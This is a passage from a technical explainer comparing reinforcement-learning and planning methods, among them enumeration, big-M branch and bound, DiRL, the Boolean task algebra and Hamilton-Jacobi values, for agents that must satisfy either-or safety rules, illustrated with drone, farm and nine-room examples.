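In the original generalised mean, Uzun and colleagues also let the engineer give each condition a whole-number weight, which could free the drone. If the fast condition has a weight of 9 and the slow condition a weight of 1, the score in the limit becomes (x₁ · x₂⁹)^(1/10), where x₁ is the slow violation and x₂ the fast one. This score falls steadily from 6.5 at 2 m/s to zero at 10 m/s, so the drone speeds up from any starting point. Any fast weight above 8 would have the same effect. But the same weights would fail on a drone whose speed can range from 1 to 9 m/s. From 4 m/s, training would push that drone up to 9 m/s, where it breaks the rule,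 although it could have complied by slowing down. The engineer therefore has to know which condition the drone can meet before choosing the weights.

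## What if the agent learns each option before choosing?

The min operator, SCRL's random draw and the smooth formulas all push the agent toward some condition before anyone knows which conditions it can meet. Enumeration postpones the choice until after training. Each condition gets its own policy, as in the bandit approach, but the engineer trains every policy fully, discards those that fail a test of the whole rule, and keeps whichever of the rest has the highest return.

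In theory this gives the right answer, because the best compliant policy is always the best policy for one of the conditions alone:

best return under "A or B" = max(best return under A, best return under B).

Each problem on the right has a single condition, so the ordinary theory of penalty factors applies to it. An infeasible condition yields a policy that fails its test and drops out. Enumeration also avoids the milder mistake of settling for the worse of two feasible conditions. With a slow limit of 4 m/s, for example, the min operator could leave the zone-crossing drone with a return of 24, whereas enumeration would keep the fast policy, which returns 30. (Zhang and colleagues ran both halves of this method as the baselines DCRL1 and DCRL2, but did not combine them.)

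Training time rises quickly when a task has many rules. Ten two-way clauses allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each is a separate training problem in which ten conditions must all hold. Each run took a little under ten minutes for a small grid on Reveron-Fonseca's laptop. At that pace, running each combination once would take about a week.

An engineer can reduce the work by first training on each of the twenty conditions alone. If one of them is infeasible, so are the 512 combinations that contain it. If three of the clauses each have one infeasible condition, only 128 combinations remain.

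It also helps to count the options before rewriting a rule as clauses. The farm's priority rule became six two-way clauses, which allow 64 combinations, but the original rule has only two options, adequate supply in all three regions or equal shares. Each of the other 62 combinations requires one of those options in full plus something extra, so the engineer can skip them.

### The planner's version

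A planner with a model of the environment can search the combinations without trying them all. It represents each "or" by a yes-or-no variable z and writes inequalities that z switches on and off. For the drone, whose speed v lies between 2 and 12 m/s, they are

v ≤ 1 + 11z and v ≥ 10 − 8(1 − z).

With z = 0, the first inequality becomes the slow condition, v ≤ 1, and the second becomes v ≥ 2, which is true anyway. With z = 1, the first becomes v ≤ 12, which is true anyway, and the second becomes the fast condition, v ≥ 10. Engineers call this a *big-M* formulation, after the letter they use for the constants, here 11 and 8. Each constant has to be big enough that its inequality rules out no legal speeds when the other option is chosen. If 9 replaced 11, choosing the fast option would cap the speed at 10 m/s and forbid legal speeds such as 12 m/s.

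The usual search method is *branch and bound*. The solver first lets z take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem easier but allows plans that break the rule. With the stronger battery, whose return is 8v − v²/2, the best plan for this relaxed problem is 8 m/s with z = 0.7. It returns 32, so no legal plan can return more than 32. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, z = 0 and z = 1. With z = 0, the speed would have to be both at most 1 and at least 2 m/s, so the solver drops that branch. With z = 1, the best speed is 10 m/s, which returns 30. No other branches remain, so 30 is the optimum.

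With ten rules, the solver fixes the choices one at a time and computes a ceiling on the return still achievable. If it has already found a plan that returns 30 and the ceiling after two choices is 28, it can skip all 256 ways of making the other eight. This works best when the ceilings are close to the best returns actually achievable, which is a reason to keep the constants small. The relaxed problem already excludes speeds below about 4.7 m/s when the constants are 11 and 8, but excludes nothing when both are 1,000.

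All of this depends on a formula for what each plan will do. A farm with finitely many states and known transition probabilities has one, because the densities obey linear balance equations, which require the time spent in each state to match the flow into it. The farm rule then becomes ρ₂ ≤ 300 + Mz and ρ₃ ≥ 800 − M(1 − z), and each branch is a linear program, which solvers handle routinely. A learning agent can't write down these balance equations because it doesn't have the transition probabilities.

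In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse agents perform without that model. They built nine industrial planning environments and tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms. To find the best possible reward for comparison, they gave the full model to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Their standard for solving an environment to "reasonable optimality" was lenient. The reward had to come within 35% of that optimum, and the constraint violation had to stay below 25.

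At least one algorithm met the standard in five of the eight cases discussed in detail, including one in which the agent switches five power generators on and off over 24 hours. Yes-or-no decisions alone therefore don't make these methods fail. No algorithm met the standard in the other three, two of which involve scheduling chemical production and one blending raw materials.

In the blending case, each blender must have either no inflow or no outflow in any period. Four blenders and six periods give 24 of these either-or rules, and about 16.8 million combinations. Checking every combination would be impractical, but Gurobi could still solve the problem. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that small changes in an action can abruptly make it infeasible, which destabilises the policy updates and the penalty factors. This is plausible, but the blending problem is also nonlinear, so the experiment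 doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the either-or rules.

### A policy for each leg of the route

When the choices come one after another, an agent can learn the options without training on every combination. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) presented an algorithm called DiRL that does this by turning a specification into a graph. Each vertex is a region the agent may have to reach, and each edge is the task of getting from one region to the next while obeying any safety condition on the way. Where the specification has an "or", the graph splits into a branch for each option.

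Their main example has nine rooms in a square. The agent starts at the bottom left and has to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right corner, then go to the top right. An obstacle stands on the way to the top left. The bottom-right corner is easier to reach, but walls block the direct path from there to the top right. The graph comes from the specification alone, so it includes an edge for that blocked leg, and the agent has to learn by trial how bad it is.

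DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge and estimates the probability p that the policy completes the edge safely. It then gives the edge a weight of −log p. The probabilities along a route multiply, so their negative logarithms add up, and the route with the lowest total weight has the highest estimated chance of success. This lets DiRL use a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

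To illustrate the search, suppose the agent reaches the top left 80% of the time and the bottom right 95%. It completes the final leg 90% of the time from the top left, but only 5% of the time from the bottom right.

| Region the search expands | Legs it trains | Total cost of each route |
|---|---|---|
| start | to the top left (0.8), to the bottom right (0.95) | top left 0.22, bottom right 0.05 |
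| bottom right | to the top right (0.05) | top right 3.05 |
| top left | to the top right (0.9) | top right 0.33 |

The search tries the bottom-right corner first because reaching it has a lower cost. Continuing from there raises the total cost to 3.05, so the search returns to the top-left corner and finds a route with a cost of 0.33. The top-left route succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the bottom-right route with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A method that committed to the corner with the lower initial cost would have taken the bottom-right route.

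DiRL trains an edge only when the search needs its cost, and it starts that training from the places where the earlier policies leave the agent. This makes the training realistic, but the cost of an edge then depends on how the agent got there. Dijkstra's algorithm assumes fixed costs, so it is only a heuristic here. Jothimurugan and colleagues still prove that a finished policy succeeds with probability at least e^(−c), where c is the cost of its route. For the better route above, this bound is 0.72. The true probability can be higher because a run may satisfy the specification by a different route.

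DiRL was compared with several earlier methods on five specifications in the nine rooms, with ten runs each. Specification 2 was a plain choice between the two corners, and most of the methods did reasonably well on it. Specification 3 added the trip to the top right, so only one corner was a good choice. Specification 5 also added the obstacle, which made the better corner the harder one to reach. DiRL learned both specifications 3 and 5. The earlier methods learned neither, except for R-AVI, which learned specification 3.

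Jothimurugan and colleagues had given R-AVI, the exception, the graph that DiRL built. R-AVI also plans over that graph, which may explain why it did better. (Their score for R-AVI counts only arrivals at the final room, so it may overstate R-AVI's performance.) Specifications 3 and 5 also require the agent to remember whether it has visited a corner. The baseline that takes the maximum of robustness scores has no such memory, so its failure is weak evidence against the maximum itself. But several other baselines did track progress through the task, and they failed too.

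DiRL scales better than enumeration because its work grows with the number of edges rather than the number of routes. Ten such choices in a row would allow 1,024 routes but need only 40 edges, because once the agent reaches a meeting point, it no longer matters which way it came. In a larger set of 16 rooms, the training DiRL needed grew roughly in line with the size of the graph.

The farm rule allows no such saving. Ten pesticide clauses all apply to the same flight, and flying over region 2 to satisfy one clause uses time and resources, which affects the others, so there is no meeting point where the agent can forget its earlier choice.

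The zone-crossing drone fits this approach better. Its rule becomes two edges to the far side of the zone, one requiring a speed of at most 1 m/s throughout and the other at least 10 m/s. The policy for the slow edge never succeeds, so that edge's cost is infinite and the search chooses the fast edge.

How the engineer writes the "or" still matters. "Reach (A or B)" and "(reach A) or (reach B)" are logically equivalent, but in DiRL the first creates a single edge and the second creates a fork and two policies. If the engineer then adds a graded reward to speed up training, the single edge uses the maximum of the two scores. This maximum is the counterpart of the min operator and can mislead the agent in the same way.

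### Combining values the agent has already learned

The agent can instead learn how good each option is and combine the estimates afterwards. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent acts as well as it can from then on. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) extended this idea so that the agent learns a separate value for each possible goal, with a large penalty for ending at a different one. To do "task 1 or task 2" without further training, the agent takes the larger of the two tasks' values for every state, goal and action, then picks the action with the highest result.

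In the test environment, each step subtracts 0.1 from the agent's return and reaching a goal adds 2. If the agent is 5 steps from goal A and 12 steps from goal B, A has a value of 1.5 and B has a value of 0.8, so for "A or B" the agent heads for A. If a wall seals off A, the agent can never reach it, and the value of trying has no lower limit. The agent then chooses B because it has the higher value, even if A is just behind the wall. Unlike the min operator, this method compares the best that any policy could do on each option, so a nearby but unreachable goal can't mislead the agent.

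Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the result is optimal if all tasks have the same states, actions and transitions, every action has a predictable result, and the rewards differ only at the goals where a run ends. A limit on total pesticide doesn't meet the last condition. The original method also can't require the agent to avoid something on the way to a goal. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* adds this ability through a scale of penalties, each large enough that the agent will accept any number of milder faults to avoid a worse one. Its theory still assumes predictable actions.

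*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that the method needs less learning than it first appeared to. If there are only two possible rewards at a goal, the agent needs just two value functions, one for a task in which every goal is desirable and one for a task in which none is. For any other task, it takes the desired goals' values from the first and the other goals' values from the second. "Or" then merges two lists of desired goals. With 16 goals, the original method would learn six value functions instead of two.

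They also show why the assumption of predictable actions matters. Suppose an agent has three actions. The first reaches A 90% of the time and otherwise fails, the second does the same for B, and the third always reaches either A or B, with equal probability. The first action is best for "A", the second for "B", and the third for "A or B", because it never fails. An agent that compares only the separate values of A and B sees 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, so it never picks the third. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that with n goals, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of desired goals (65,535 sets for 16 goals) may have a different best action.

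The formula at the start of this section is exact when the conditions apply to averages, as they do in SCRL, but not when each run must reach A or B. In the same example, training one policy for A and another for B gives a success rate of at most 90%, even though there is a policy that always succeeds. The engineer would have to train a third policy to reach either A or B.

In practice, a little randomness does limited harm. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof varied the probability that the agent would slip in a random direction from 0 to 0.5. With 16 goals, returns stayed close to the optimum at low slip rates and fell further below it as slipping became more common. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also report near-optimal results in some random environments.

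### Values for the best and worst moments

Ordinary value functions add up rewards, but many safety rules depend on a single moment, such as the drone's closest approach to a wall. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a branch of control theory, uses values that record the best or worst score along a run. The value is positive if the agent can complete the task from its current state and negative if it can't. Recent work has extended these values to compound tasks.

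Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, prove an exact way to split up the task of reaching two targets in either order. Let r₁ and r₂ score how well the agent's current position meets each target, and let V₁ and V₂ be the best scores it could still achieve on each. The agent first learns V₁ and V₂, then learns to reach a state that maximises

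max( min(r₁, V₂), min(r₂, V₁) ).

The first part covers reaching target 1 now and target 2 later, and the second part covers the opposite order. For example, a jumping robot might score 3 by diving into target 1 but land so badly that it can then score at most −2 on target 2. If it visits target 2 first, it scores 1 there and can still score 2 on target 1. Each order's overall score is the lower of its two target scores, which gives −2 for the first order and 1 for the second, so the robot should start with target 2.

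In tests on simulated robots and aircraft, most of the ten competing algorithms often achieved at least one of the two objectives, which is all an either-or rule requires, but few achieved both. When both options are achievable, as in specification 2 of the nine rooms, even methods that don't treat "or" specially can do well.

Sharpless and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* that when actions have predictable results, an agent facing an "or" should compute the value of each option at the start, choose the one with the highest value, and follow the best policy for that option to the end. The drone's best possible score is −1 on the slow condition, at 2 m/s, and 2 on the fast condition, at 12 m/s, so it picks the fast one wherever it starts. Changing the units can't reverse this, because a negative score stays negative.

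These values measure safety margins, though, not returns. With the slow limit at 4 m/s, each condition has a best score of 2, one at 2 m/s and the other at 12 m/s. With the stronger battery, those speeds give returns of 14 and 24, but the drone could also comply at 10 m/s and get a return of 30. An engineer who cares about the return would use the values only to rule out impossible options.

The agent often has to remember what it has already done. If it must visit two targets on opposite sides of a room, it needs to know which one it has visited when it is in the middle. Otherwise it would always turn the same way there. Sharpless and colleagues prove that remembering the best score so far on each target is enough. Similarly, if the task is "first A then B, or first C then D", an agent that has done A must remember to go on to B, because doing D would complete neither option.

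Memory also prevents endless delay. In an example from So and colleagues, the agent can move to either of two states, 0 and 1, at any step and must eventually reach 1. Staying at 0 never lowers its value, because it can always go to 1 later. A policy that only picks an action with the highest value may therefore stay at 0 forever. They fix this by requiring the agent to achieve the best score in the shortest possible time, which it can do with a countdown.

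Their proof covers many combinations of "or", "until" and "always", but not all. For example, it doesn't cover the requirement that at every moment either p₁ holds or the agent will later achieve p₂ and then p₃. Real safety rules could easily take that form. In *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) turn the broader theory into a learning algorithm and test it on a team of drones and a four-legged robot.

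Disturbances can also make the separate values misleading. If a hostile wind can push a drone toward either of two landing pads, the drone can't guarantee reaching a particular pad, but it may be able to guarantee landing on one of the two. Taking the better of the two separate values would wrongly suggest that the task is impossible. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, show how to split such tasks exactly, provided that postponing the later part never makes the whole task easier. This condition holds when the later part is to reach some goals by a deadline, since starting later leaves less time, but it can fail if the constraints become stricter after the first goal.

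### What each method needs

| Method | Needs | Learns | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | ordinary training runs | one policy per option | the number of combinations; exact only for rules on averages |
| Big-M with branch and bound | a full model | nothing | no use without the model |
| DiRL | resets to states the agent has already visited | one policy per edge it explores | rules must be about events in a run |
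| Boolean task algebra | predictable actions, the same in every task | values for every goal | rules must be about where a run ends |
| Hamilton-Jacobi values | predictable actions, or a model of the disturbance | values for each part of the task | rules must be about the best or worst moment |

Results can be predictable even if the agent doesn't know them in advance. In the Boolean task algebra and in the learning algorithm of Sharpless and colleagues, the agent can discover them by trial and error, whereas Hirsch and colleagues assume that the engineer has the equations of motion. DiRL's resets are easy in a simulator but hard on a real farm. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest instead running the policies learned so far until the agent reaches the right region, which takes longer.

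Enumeration is the only method in the table that works for the farm rule without changes or a model, and it needs only two policies because the rule has two conditions. The other methods could apply if the engineer added the amount each region has received so far to the agent's state. "Region 3 has received 800 units" would then be an event that either happens during a run or doesn't. But this would change the rule, which would have to hold in every run instead of on average.

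### When a training run fails

Enumeration and DiRL both judge an option by the policy that training produced, which may be much worse than the best policy available. If that policy passes a reliable test, its condition is feasible, but it may fail because of an infeasible condition, a poor step size or bad luck. In the medical priority task, for instance, DCRL1 failed on a condition that was feasible.

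DiRL is exposed to this because it trains each edge only once. In the nine-room example, suppose training toward the top-left corner had produced a policy that succeeds 4% of the time instead of 80%. That route would have a success rate of 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, so the search would choose the blocked route, whose success rate is 0.0475.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence that a condition is infeasible, but how strong depends on how reliable the training is. Suppose an engineer initially gives a condition a 50% chance of being feasible. If training succeeds on 70% of runs when the condition is feasible, and runs fail independently, three failures raise the probability that it is infeasible to 97%. If the success rate is 20% instead, three failures raise that probability to only 66%.

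The engineer can check the training method on an easier version of the same condition. On the farm where region 2 always receives at least 400 units, policies trained with caps of 600 and 500 should succeed. If they do, but policies trained with caps of 350 and 300 both stop at about 400, the drone probably can't go lower. If training also fails with a cap of 600, the problem is more likely to be the training.

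In principle, the sign of the exact Hamilton-Jacobi value shows whether the agent can complete the task. But a neural network only approximates this value, and a small error can flip the sign when the value is near zero. Proving that the task is infeasible therefore requires an exact calculation, which needs a model of the environment.

Discarding a feasible condition by mistake loses some return if another policy passes the test, but leaves no compliant policy if that condition was the only feasible one. If the engineer mistakenly keeps an infeasible condition, training time is wasted, but testing every policy before use prevents a rule-breaking one from being used. It therefore makes sense to drop conditions freely once one policy has passed, and to retrain on all of them if none has.
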